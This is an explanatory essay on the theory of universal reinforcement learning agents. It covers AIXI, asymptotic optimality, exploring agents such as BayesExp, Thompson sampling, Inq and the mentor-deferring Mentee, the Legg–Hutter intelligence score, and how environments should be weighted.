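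All of these arguments take the agent's probabilities as given. The child had good grounds for thinking that he would fall, but AIXI's initial probabilities come from program lengths on a reference machine. A one-bit difference in those lengths can reverse the decision, and the agent, unlike a predictor, may never recover from it. If the agent with p = 0.03 used a machine on which the program for the good option was one bit shorter, with everything else unchanged, the odds would double and p would rise to about 0.058. The agent would then try the option and earn 1 forever instead of 0.5.

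In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, a reader asked why, if it is reasonable to stop exploring, we shouldn't recommend Bayes-optimal agents rather than asymptotically optimal ones. The reply was that we can say very little about how much a Bayes-optimal agent will explore or learn, because that depends entirely on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. A Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety less badly than an asymptotically optimal one, but it isn't guaranteed to get the balance right.

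Stopping seems to be the correct decision for an agent whose probabilities deserve trust. Orseau's theorem doesn't count against this, because it would also apply to an agent with excellent probabilities. But "most rational" then means most rational relative to a prior, and nobody has found an objective way to choose one for AIXI. Leike and Hutter are right that the agent can't rely on its own experience to make up for a bad prior.

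AIXI's weakness is in the data it gathers, not in what it infers from them. Leike points out that a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally from a history produced by another policy, if that policy explores enough. He explains that AIXI can't get the same result by exploring until some step t and then switching to maximising expected reward. It would have to wait until its value was close to the best attainable one, which it can't check without knowing the true environment. Choosing a very late t doesn't help either, because the agent's weights at the switch are just another prior over what may happen next, so Orseau's theorem still applies.

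## Agents that keep exploring, and the price they pay

To be asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, an agent must keep exploring throughout its life, but rarely enough that it loses almost no reward in the long run. Leike adds that it must explore for an entire effective horizon at a time. Suppose a long corridor gives no reward, but a door at the far end may one day open onto a prize. An agent that always turns back halfway can't see whether the door is open, however many times it visits.

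Researchers have built four agents that meet these demands in different ways.

| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee proved | Environments | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst explorer (2011) | Random actions in random bursts | Weak asymptotic optimality | Deterministic, computable | Geometric |
| BayesExp (2013) | Seeks information for a whole horizon when there is enough to gain | Weak asymptotic optimality | Any countable class, including random environments | Horizon negligible compared with the agent's age |
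| Thompson sampling (2016) | Acts as if one environment drawn from its beliefs were the true one | Asymptotic optimality in mean | Any countable class, including random environments | Any with a finite sum |
| Inq (2019) | Seeks information with a probability that depends on the expected gain | Strong asymptotic optimality | All computable, including random environments | Bounded horizon |

### Random bursts

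Lattimore and Hutter start from a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments. At each step their agent does the following.

1. It finds the first environment on the list that agrees with everything observed so far.
2. It takes the best action for that environment, unless it is in a burst of exploration.
3. At step n it starts a burst with probability 1/n. The burst lasts log n steps, and during it the agent picks its actions by tossing a coin.

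With natural logarithms, bursts take up only about 100 of the first million steps on average, and their share keeps falling toward zero.

The proof of weak optimality first shows that the agent eventually settles on some model ν. If the true environment is number 500 on the list, the agent never moves past it, because its predictions are never false. The agent therefore changes its model at most 499 times. The final model ν may be wrong, but its predictions always match what the agent sees.

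Suppose that the best policy for ν kept falling short in the true environment by some fixed amount on average. Bursts would then begin infinitely often at moments when the shortfall was large, because the chances 1/n add up to infinity over any fixed share of all steps. At each such moment, the best actions in the true environment would produce, within some number h of steps, a percept that is impossible under ν. A burst has a chance of roughly 2 to the power −h of choosing exactly those actions. Under geometric discounting h stays fixed, so with probability 1 some burst eventually succeeds and ν drops off the list. This contradicts the assumption that ν is the final model, so the shortfall can't persist.

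This guarantee has no useful time limit. For a discount factor of 0.95 and h = 59, the bursts become long enough only after about 10²⁵ steps, and even then each has roughly a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of finding the right sequence. The agent is also incomputable, because no program can carry out the first step in general.

### Exploring when there is something to learn

Lattimore and Hutter expected that AIXI would become weakly optimal if someone added a similar exploration component. Lattimore did this in his 2013 thesis with BayesExp, which plans its exploration instead of tossing coins. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents software for running small versions of these agents, describes BayesExp as tracking two values: the highest reward it can expect and the most information it can expect to gain. The information gain measures how far an experience h′ shifts the agent's weights on the environments:

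$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h h') \log \frac{w(\nu \mid h h')}{w(\nu \mid h)}.$$

If the expected gain is above a threshold ε_t that falls toward zero, BayesExp follows the most informative policy for an effective horizon. Otherwise it acts like AIXI.

Suppose an agent never tries an option because it gives that option only a 3% chance of being good. A single try would show whether the option is good and provide 0.19 bits of information on average. With the same belief, BayesExp tries the option as soon as its threshold falls below 0.19 bits, even though it expects to lose reward by doing so.

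Such attempts become rarer because the agent can't expect to gain more information over its whole life than it lacked at the start, which is measured by the *entropy* of its initial weights. With an entropy of 20 bits and a threshold of 0.01, it can expect at most 2,000 phases of exploration. For a discount factor of 0.95, each phase lasts 90 steps, so the total is at most 180,000 steps, or 18% of the first million and 0.018% of the first billion. The number of phases can grow like 1/ε_t and each lasts H_t(ε_t) steps, where H_t is the effective horizon, which is why the theorem requires H_t(ε_t)/ε_t to become negligible compared with the agent's age t. According to Leike, some threshold meets this condition whenever the horizon grows more slowly than t.

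### Acting on a sampled environment

A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. It needs no separate measure of information. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues extended it to arbitrary countable classes of environments in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016).

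In the example with the 3% chance, the agent draws the good environment about once in 33 draws and then tries the option. It makes a new draw every 90 steps, so this takes about 3,000 steps on average. If the agent draws an environment that predicts rewards that are too high, it follows the policy that looks best there and learns from getting less than predicted. If the predictions are too low, it may learn nothing, because they may still be right for the policy it follows. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent continues to draw it, or others that lead to equally good policies, and the higher rewards it then gets are evidence against the environments that predicted too little. Leike and his co-authors regard this as the intuition for deterministic environments. In random ones, a low reward may just be bad luck, so they needed a different proof.

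Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling goes to zero, whatever the discount function. This is optimality in mean, which does not imply weak optimality, and they explicitly left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues later listed it as weakly optimal, but the 2016 theorem does not establish that.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. Suppose the agent can get a reward of 1/2 per step at home or make a two-step trip to a place where a prize may have appeared. There is no prize, but one could still appear later, so the agent keeps sampling environments that contain one and setting out. Halfway there, the best action is to turn back, but the agent goes on because it has committed to the sampled environment. With a discount factor of 0.95, going on lowers its value by at least 0.024, however late in its life it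 makes the trip.

BayesExp explores thoroughly enough to predict the results of every policy, including useless ones. Thompson sampling tries only policies that would be best in some environment that its observations haven't ruled out, so in some classes of environments it never learns to predict the results of other policies.

### How randomness makes strong optimality possible

Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof relied on a step T after which a strongly optimal policy never again plays "down" six times in a row. A reward hidden behind a later run of six "downs" would therefore never be found. Suppose instead that a randomised agent plays "down" at step t with probability t to the power −1/6, deciding afresh each time. This probability falls towards zero, from 10% at step 1,000,000 to 1% at step 10¹², so in the dull environment, where "down" earns nothing, the agent's value still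 converges to the best possible value of 1/2. The chance that six "downs" in a row begin at step t is about 1/t. These chances add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent makes infinitely many such runs. There is then no step T, and the agent eventually finds the reward wherever it is hidden.

The agent must not decide on all six actions at once. If it did, its value would fall to 3/8 or less at the start of every run, and an agent whose value keeps dropping like this forever isn't strongly optimal. Cohen and colleagues give the same reason for not letting their agent commit to long explorations.

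A fixed exploration schedule is not enough in some environments. Suppose something worth discovering is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that explores with probability 1/t takes only one of these opportunities on average, even over an infinite lifetime, and has a 29% chance of taking none. Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, therefore bases its exploration on what there is to learn.

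Inq considers *expeditions* of every length m. An expedition is a plan for the next m steps that maximises the expected information gain. At each step Inq may take the first action of a new expedition or the next action of one that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier. It takes the action belonging to a particular expedition with probability

$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$

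where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information gain that the agent expected at the start of the expedition, and η is a constant. With the remaining probability it maximises expected reward, as AIXI does. The first term ensures that the probabilities never add up to more than 1. It limits ρ to 1/2 for expeditions of one step, 1/12 for two steps and 1/36 for three. To complete a three-step expedition, Inq has to choose it at each of the three steps, which happens at most about once in 47,000 opportunities.

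These small chances are enough for the proof. Suppose some m-step expedition had an expected information gain of at least g infinitely often. Each time, Inq would complete it with at least some fixed positive probability, and so would gain at least a fixed amount of information on average. These gains would add up without limit, but the total expected gain cannot exceed the finite entropy of Inq's initial weights. So the expected gain from every expedition goes to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Once even the most informative plan has almost no expected gain, Inq's predictions must be nearly correct for every course of action over any fixed number of steps. It can then choose almost as well as an agent that knows the environment.

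The theorem covers any class of environments that contains the true one, and any initial weights with finite entropy. To guarantee finite entropy for the class of all computable environments, Cohen and his co-authors make the weights fall slightly faster than 2 to the power −K. They also assume a bounded horizon. If the agent kept looking further ahead, its predictions might never become accurate that far out, and they tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal. For the class of all computable environments, Inq is incomputable, as every strongly optimal agent must be.

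Cohen and his co-authors also tested an approximation of Inq on 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids. Each grid had one dispenser, a cell that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the agent entered it. They averaged results over 50 runs, with a discount factor of 0.99, a planner that looked six steps ahead, and 600 simulated futures per decision. On the smaller grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well. On the larger one, Inq matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling probably did worse because it often sampled a grid whose dispenser was more than six steps away. Its planner then found no reward within reach, so the agent moved at random, while Inq and BayesExp always had a reason to visit new cells.

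The experiment supports information gain as a practical way to search a grid, but it hardly tests the theorem. The agents planned six steps ahead, far short of their effective horizon, because the first six steps carry only 6% of the discount weight when the discount factor is 0.99. The grids also had no traps, and according to the paper, good exploration in a grid like this just means visiting new cells.

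### Regret and recoverable mistakes

An agent can fall into a trap and still be asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since any of them might hide a large reward.

Regret does count traps, so for their result about regret Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is *recoverable*:

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbf{E}^{\pi^*_\nu}_{\nu}\!\left[V^*_\nu(h_t)\right]-\mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[V^*_\nu(h_t)\right]\right| \to 0.$$

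The first term is the value available at step t to an agent that has acted optimally so far. The second is the value available to an agent that has followed π until then and acts optimally afterwards. In a recoverable environment, the difference between the two goes to zero as t grows, however bad π is.

They proved that a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment, meaning that its regret per step goes to zero. The theorem also requires positive discount weights that never increase and a horizon that becomes negligible compared with the agent's age. Under these conditions, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret. So does Inq when its horizon is bounded, because strong optimality implies optimality in mean. The guarantee for a 2008 agent that also explored in bursts needed a comparable assumption. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically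 Optimal* describes that guarantee as limited to environments with a restrictive "value-preservation property".

With geometric discounting, recoverability is a very strong assumption. If it takes ten steps without reward to walk back from a mistake, the agent loses the same share of the remaining weight at any age, so the environment doesn't count as recoverable. The theorem would apply only if the agent could recover faster and faster. Leike and colleagues suggest giving step t a weight of e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the horizon grow, but more slowly than the agent's age. Ten steps then carry about 5% of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000. With this discount function, any finite environment in which the agent can always get from one state to another is recoverable. Inq loses its guarantee of strong optimality because the horizon is no longer bounded, but Thompson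 sampling keeps its guarantee of optimality in mean.

When mistakes are permanent, discounting can give even a fully informed agent linear regret by leading it to choose a short-term gain over a larger long-term reward. Suppose an agent must choose once between an action that earns 1 per step for 20 steps and nothing afterwards, and an action that earns 0.5 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first has a value of 0.64 and the second 0.5, so the agent takes the first. After a million steps, its regret is nearly half a million.

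### Trying everything

In 2020, Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that agents that are asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments must take such risks. Their theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called *No Heaven*, which is that the agent's value never comes arbitrarily close to 1. The assumption allows occasional rewards of 1, even infinitely many, as long as they do not fill the agent's horizon.

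The theorem applies to any event, such as the agent's destruction. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if a situation that a program can recognise keeps recurring, and some computable plan of fixed length, started in that situation, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Under No Heaven, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or reach a point after which the event is no longer accessible in this sense. Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible.

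Suppose an agent earns 0.7 per step and repeatedly passes a cliff, where each jump has a 1% chance of destroying it. It survives 999 jumps and then never jumps again. Some computable environment is identical to the true one except that the 1,000th jump leads to heaven, where the agent would earn 1 per step forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it stops jumping in the second one too. There it falls short of the best possible reward by 0.3 per step every time it passes the cliff, so it isn't strongly optimal. The same argument applies if it stops after any other number of jumps. A strongly optimal agent must therefore keep jumping as long as it keeps coming to the cliff, and its chance of surviving 500 jumps is 0.7%.

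The general proof replaces the jump with any computable plan of any length. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it covers only situations that recur in a positive share of all steps. Such an agent could avoid a cliff that it passes more and more rarely. According to Cohen and colleagues, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything in this way, even in environments that violate No Heaven.

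"Incapacitated" is a loaded word for the second outcome. If someone permanently fences the agent off from the cliff, the agent's destruction may become inaccessible, which satisfies the theorem without any harm. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word would not suit a chess program that can't destroy itself, but they argue that it suits an advanced agent in the real world, since almost any real capability includes some means of self-destruction. That is plausible for an agent with wide powers, but it is an empirical claim that the proof doesn't establish.

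The theorem also depends on the size of the class of environments. The agent has to jump because it can't rule out an environment in which the next jump leads to heaven, however little weight that environment has. An agent that is allowed to exclude such environments in advance can stop jumping, but it is then asymptotically optimal only in the smaller class, and someone has to know which environments are safe to exclude.

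### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues respond by giving up asymptotic optimality. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, such as a human, and otherwise maximises expected reward like AIXI. As with Inq, the probability of handing over depends on the expected information gain, but the information now includes what the mentor's policy is. With a bounded horizon and finite-entropy weights that include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, they proved two results, each with probability 1:

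- The probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.
- In the long run, Mentee's value is at least as high as the value of following the mentor from the same situation.

The mentor need not be an expert, and Mentee may surpass it.

An experiment compared Mentee with the other agents on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor in 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). The other agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison was uneven because only Mentee could draw on the mentor's knowledge, but the design is meant to supply knowledge that an agent needs to explore safely and can't safely collect for itself.

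Mentee's guarantee does not make it safe overall. It explores as safely as its mentor, but when maximising reward it may still enter a trap where it wrongly expects to do well. The mentor may also have avoided a dangerous sequence of actions only because it was complicated and unfamiliar. Cohen and colleagues compare the arrangement to childhood, when parents try to keep mistakes survivable until the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

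*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the 2025 extension of AIXI to agents that model themselves as part of the world, also has a convergence guarantee weaker than asymptotic optimality. Its agents approach a *subjective* equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs. An agent can satisfy this condition forever while holding a wrong belief about an option it never tries. The guarantee therefore doesn't require agents to try dangerous actions, but it also doesn't prevent their initial weights from having a lasting influence on them.

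## Whether the score rewards asymptotically optimal agents

The Legg–Hutter score does not reward asymptotic optimality. With discounted rewards, nearly all of an agent's score comes from its early steps, and asymptotic optimality does not restrict what an agent does in any finite number of steps. An asymptotically optimal agent can therefore score close to the maximum or close to the minimum, and an agent that is not asymptotically optimal can also score close to the maximum.

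Some of the confusion arises because "optimal" can refer to different properties. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI's optimality guarantee as the basis of the score. That guarantee is Bayes optimality, which AIXI has even though it is not weakly asymptotically optimal.

### The tail lemma

Suppose two policies act alike for the first k steps. In any environment they earn the same expected reward during those steps, so their values can differ only in what they earn later. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the later part can't be worth more than the share of the discount weight that is left after step k. If Γ_t is the total weight from step t onwards, then

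$$\left|V^{\pi_1}_{\nu} - V^{\pi_2}_{\nu}\right| \le \frac{\Gamma_{k+1}}{\Gamma_1} \quad \text{for every environment } \nu.$$

Leike and Hutter take this lemma from Lattimore's 2013 thesis. For a constant discount factor γ, the right-hand side is γ^k. An agent's score is its value in the universal mixture, so the same bound applies to the difference between two agents' scores for any reference machine.

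| Discount | Steps until less than 0.01 of the weight is left | Steps until less than 0.0001 is left |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.95 | 90 | 180 |
| γ = 0.99 | 459 | 917 |
| γ = 0.999 | 4,603 | 9,206 |
| Step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)) | 100 | 10,000 |

In the last row, the agent's horizon grows with its age, but the first 100 steps still determine 99% of its value as seen from the start.

### A high score without later learning

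By the lemma, an agent that uses a look-up table to copy AIXI's first 90 actions scores within 0.01 of the maximum, whatever it does afterwards. If it then repeats one fixed action forever, it is not weakly asymptotically optimal. In an environment that from step 91 gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other, the agent falls short of the optimum by 1 at every step from then on. Its average shortfall therefore tends to 1, whereas weak asymptotic optimality requires it to tend to 0.

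The same construction works for any deterministic policy in place of AIXI. Leike and Hutter conclude that the scores of computable policies are *dense* among all scores, meaning that for any policy and any tolerance, some computable policy's score is within that tolerance of the original policy's score.

Leike extends the theorem to policies that randomise. The table then stores rounded probabilities instead of actions. If rounding shifts at most 0.0001 of the probability between actions at each step, 90 steps of rounding change the score by at most 0.009, and the steps the table leaves out change it by at most another 0.01. Randomising also lets an agent attain any score between the lowest and the highest. To score r, an agent tosses a biased coin once at the start, follows AIXI with probability (r − lowest)/(highest − lowest), and otherwise follows the policy that minimises expected reward.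 If the lowest and highest scores were 0.1 and 0.9, following AIXI with probability 3/4 would give a score of 0.7.

Computable policies can get arbitrarily close to the maximum score, but Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.

If an agent has a finite lifetime, so that only its first m steps count, every policy satisfies the formula for strong asymptotic optimality, yet their scores can still differ widely. Leike and Hutter set the value of every policy to 0 once no discount weight is left, so no policy falls short of any other after step m. Lattimore and Hutter's assumptions exclude this case. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) points out that a finite lifetime also makes AIXI's policy computable, because the policy then fits into finitely many bits.

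The density theorem also weakens an argument from 2007. Legg and Hutter cited proofs that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can, and concluded that "agents with very high universal intelligence are extremely powerful and general". Those proofs do not carry over to every agent that scores nearly as high as AIXI. The 90-step table, for example, has a very high score but doesn't converge to anything useful. To score that high, it must still earn a lot of reward early on, averaged over the environments, which is already difficult.

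### A high score with later learning

Two conclusions follow from the lemma, though Leike and Hutter do not draw them. First, an asymptotically optimal agent can score close to the maximum. One example is an agent that follows AIXI for 90 steps and then switches to Inq, the strongly asymptotically optimal agent that Cohen and colleagues constructed.

Inq then acts in the rest of the environment after those 90 steps. The rest is also a computable environment, because a program can store the finite history, so Inq's guarantee still applies. With a constant discount factor, the weights from step 91 onwards have the same proportions as the weights from step 1, so the shortfalls are the same. The combined agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal, and it scores within 0.01 of AIXI. If Inq took over at step 180 instead, the combined agent would score within 0.0001 of AIXI.

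To reach the exact maximum score, a policy must maximise expected reward in the universal mixture after every history it can produce, since a worse choice after any of them would lower its expected reward. Such a policy acts like AIXI, with some rule for breaking ties, on all its own histories, and by Orseau's theorem no such policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. However, a strongly asymptotically optimal policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

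This is possible because late exploration hardly affects the score. Suppose again that a known option gives a reward of 0.5 per step and an untried one has a 3% chance of giving 1 per step forever. Trying the untried option at step 1 lowers the agent's expected value by about 0.009. First trying it at step 91 lowers the expected value by only 0.00009, and if the option is good, the agent still receives 1 at every step from then on.

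### Asymptotic optimality with a low score

An asymptotically optimal agent can also score badly. An agent that acts at random for its first 90 steps and then follows Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, but its score is within 0.01 of the random agent's. If it instead spends those 90 steps following the policy that minimises expected reward, its score is within 0.01 of the lowest possible. It still counts as asymptotically optimal even if it has entered a trap by then.

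Unlike these agents, which nobody would build, Thompson sampling is a serious proposal. Leike and colleagues show that it can score very well or very badly depending on its initial weights, although it is asymptotically optimal in mean in both cases.

The good case relies on the fact that the universal mixture ξ can itself be one of the environments in the class. If ξ gets a weight of 0.999 and the original environments share the remaining 0.001 in their old proportions, the overall mixture stays the same, because averaging ξ with itself gives ξ. The agent now almost always draws ξ first and follows AIXI for an effective horizon. If that horizon is 90 steps, the agent scores within about 0.011 of the maximum.

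Thompson sampling can do badly when there are many options. In an example with 101 options, the first always gives a reward of 0.99. One of the other 100 gives 1 and the rest give 0, and each of the 100 is equally likely to be the one that gives 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy on average is to take the first option forever, for a value of 0.99. Thompson sampling never takes it, because in each of the 100 possible environments another option is better. It picks one of the other 100 options at random and keeps to it for 90 steps, so its expected value is about 0.01.

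On average, Thompson sampling goes nearly 4,500 steps without reward before it finds the good option. After that it earns 1 per step, while the agent with the highest average value earns 0.99 and never learns which option is better. Thompson sampling would need about another 440,000 steps to catch up in total reward. The example averages over only 100 environments, but it shows that an agent can learn everything it needs to act optimally and still have almost the lowest value.

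*A Model-Free Universal AI* describes a newer agent, AIQI, which predicts the discounted reward that will follow each action instead of modeling its environment. It makes these predictions with a weighted mixture of predictors, and it takes a random action with a small fixed probability. Kim and Lee, who designed it, prove that its long-run shortfall can be kept below any chosen ε. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, their conditions require at least 226 steps between the results that update any one of its mixtures. AIQI therefore keeps its initial weights on the predictors for the first 226 steps, and by then less than 0.00001 of the discount weight is left. Its score depends almost entirely on those initial weights, while the guarantee only requires that they give the correct predictors some weight.

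Kim and Lee also prove that if a policy's long-run shortfall is at most ε in every environment of a class, its value in the mixture of those environments eventually comes within ε of the best possible. This does not imply that such policies score well, because the score is the mixture value before the first step, while the lemma concerns the value after a long history, when the agent has updated its weights. A score computed from a late enough step, with updated weights, would favour strongly asymptotically optimal agents. AIXI would still rank first, though, because it maximises expected reward in the mixture at every step.

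### If total reward has a cap instead

Legg and Hutter's original measure has no discount, and the tail lemma fails for it. For any k, some environment gives no reward for the first k steps and all of its reward afterwards. Two policies that agree for k steps can differ in value by as much as 1 in that environment. Such an environment can be simple even when k is huge. The number 10¹⁰⁰ has a short description, so a program that gives no reward until step 10¹⁰⁰ can also be short.

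A near-top score doesn't require later learning in this version either, though the argument is weaker. A policy's score is a sum of expected rewards, one for each step, and the sum is at most 1. So if a policy scores within 0.005 of the upper limit, there is some finite k for which its first k steps contribute all but 0.005 of its score. An agent that follows a table of the policy's actions for those k steps keeps that part of the score whatever it does next, so it scores within 0.01 of the limit. But k now depends on the policy and the reference machine, and it may be astronomically large.

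Even this argument can fail for policies with lower scores. An agent that never presses the one-time button, whose reward grows the longer the agent waits, gets nothing. Another agent may copy this one for a million cycles, then press the button and get almost 1, so agreeing for longer does not bring their values closer together.

The combination of AIXI and an exploring agent is also unsupported when rewards are capped, because neither Inq's guarantee nor Lattimore and Hutter's existence proof covers that case.

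### What each standard is for

The score suits someone who has a prior worth trusting and cares about reward from the first step. It penalises slow learning and falling into traps early, in proportion to the weight of the environments where they occur. Asymptotic optimality is a better criterion for someone who has no such prior and can wait, because it requires eventual success in every environment of the class, whatever the reference machine. However, that success means little after a bad start, and Cohen and colleagues call asymptotic optimality a much weaker result than sublinear regret.

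Requiring both a high score and asymptotic optimality would still admit agents that are useless for a very long time. Suppose an agent follows AIXI for 90 steps, does nothing for the next billion, and then follows Inq. With a discount factor of 0.95, it scores within 0.01 of the maximum and is strongly asymptotically optimal. Only a guarantee about performance in finite time would rule this agent out, and Leike considers such a guarantee impossible without further assumptions about the environment.

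## How environments should be weighted

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the Legg–Hutter score as the standard example of a *weighted intelligence measure*, a weighted sum of an agent's values over environments. The weights in such a sum need not come from program length, as the Legg–Hutter weights of 2 to the power −K do. Researchers have proposed other weights mainly to avoid depending on a reference machine or because they think simple environments count for too much.

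### Complexity or difficulty

Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty. They consider a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, so an environment can be complex but easy. Their example is an environment with a rich set of relationships between actions and observations, which therefore needs a long program, but which gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They weight by complexity because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect reward.

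In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) objects that programs play a different role in the Legg–Hutter score than in Solomonoff's theory. In Solomonoff's theory, programs are possible explanations of data, and Occam's razor favours short ones. The Legg–Hutter score uses programs to test an agent, and longer programs pose harder tests, which arguably deserve more weight. Hibbard also gives a reason to favour short programs, which is that they turn up more often in random bits, and one may want to weight environments by their probability. He kept the objection in the version published in 2009, although its reviewers had discouraged it.

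A related worry is that simple tasks rank agents in the wrong order. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, point out that a very simple program can beat the smartest human at many simple tasks, so giving those tasks heavy weights could rank the program above the human. One could exclude tasks below some minimum complexity, but they regard any cutoff as arbitrary.

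In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) measures a task's difficulty by the complexity of an acceptable policy for it, rather than by the complexity of the task itself. The C-test, an earlier test that he helped to design, asks people to continue sequences of letters. Its tasks have the same complexity as their solutions, because the program that generates a sequence also continues it. In interactive tasks, the two complexities can differ.

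It is hard to say how much reward should count as "acceptable". Suppose a one-bit policy earns a reward of 0.42 and a two-bit policy earns 0.78. If difficulty is the lowest number of bits per unit of reward, the first policy determines it, with 2.38 bits per unit against 2.56 for the second, although one more bit would nearly double the reward. Hernández-Orallo sees no clear reason why twice the reward should be worth twice the bits. One could instead require the highest attainable reward, but that may be hard to calculate.

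Infinitely many environments share each level of difficulty. Doing nothing is a perfect policy in all the environments that always give full reward, for example, whatever else happens in them. The measure therefore needs weights w(h) for the levels and further weights p(μ|h) within each level:

$$\Psi(\pi) = \sum_{h} w(h) \sum_{\mu \text{ of difficulty } h} p(\mu \mid h)\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

With equal weights for all difficulty levels, an agent that masters every task up to level 20 scores twice as much as one that stops at level 10. This matches the intuition that harder tasks should count at least as much as easy ones. But there is no highest level, so an agent that earned 0.1 at every level would have an infinite score. Equal weights work only if performance falls fast enough as difficulty rises, or if the levels are capped.

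Weighting by difficulty reduces the effect of the reference machine. Changing the machine changes the length of a task's shortest acceptable policy by at most c bits, so the task moves by at most c levels. This shift has little effect if neighbouring levels have similar weights, whereas with weights of 2^(−K) a change of c bits can multiply a weight by 2^c. Hernández-Orallo likewise notes that the invariance theorem is more informative about K than about probabilities derived from it, because the smallest values of K carry most of the probability. The choice of machine still matters within each level. One option he examines for weighting tasks within a level is a universal distribution, and a bad choice of machine could then give one task nearly all of the level's weight.

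Someone about to place an agent in an unknown environment needs weights that reflect how probable each environment is, not how difficult. Weighting by difficulty is more useful to an examiner who wants to tell able agents apart, since tasks that almost every agent can do help little with that.

### How much weight complex environments carry

Samuel Alexander complains in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits almost completely determine the score. Testing this requires adding up the weights of all the more complex environments.

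K allows only programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) proves that under this rule the weights 2 to the power −K of all strings add up to at most 1. A program that prints n irregular bits must therefore also convey where they stop. It can do so by first giving the number n, which takes K(n) bits, and then listing the string. Each n-bit string thus has a complexity of at most n + K(n) + c, for some constant c. As there are 2ⁿ of them, their combined weight is at least

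$$2^{n}\cdot 2^{-(n + K(n) + c)} = 2^{-c}\cdot 2^{-K(n)}.$$

Each string also defines its own environment, such as one that rewards the agent for predicting the string's bits. Describing this environment takes a fixed number of bits more than describing the string. The number of strings with complexity at most n is about 2^(n − K(n)), by the counting theorem for this kind of complexity. The total weight of level n is therefore about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor.

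The combined weight of the n-bit strings shrinks very slowly as n grows. K(n) is at most about 2 log₂ n plus a constant, so this weight is at least some constant divided by n². Summed over all lengths above 100, that bound is about a hundredth of the constant, whereas 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁻³⁰. Some enormous lengths have far more weight than the bound suggests. The number 10¹⁰⁰ has a short description, and if that takes 30 bits, the strings of that length have a combined weight of about a billionth, again up to a constant. Many long strings are also complex. According to *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method*, the number of n-bit strings with the maximum complexity is of order 2ⁿ, a fixed share of all n-bit strings.

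The constant depends on the machine, and we can see how much this matters from Hernández-Orallo's example codes. Suppose every program describes a different task.

| Code | Share of the weight beyond 100 bits |
|---|---|
| One program of each length | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Words of 4 bits, one of them reserved as an end marker | 20% |
| Words of 12 bits, one of them reserved as an end marker | 99.8% |

In the second code, 15 of the 16 possible words can continue a program, so each extra word multiplies the combined weight by 15/16. The weights of the levels do not always fall geometrically, however. Hernández-Orallo infers that they must, since their sum would otherwise be infinite, but weights proportional to 1/n² also have a finite sum. On a universal machine, the weights fall at least that slowly. He cites a proof that the average complexity under these weights is infinite, which would be impossible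 if they fell geometrically.

Alexander's figure of 100 bits is therefore wrong as a general claim, though it may be nearly right on a particular machine. Hibbard correctly makes the more careful claim that, on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. That number can be extremely large.

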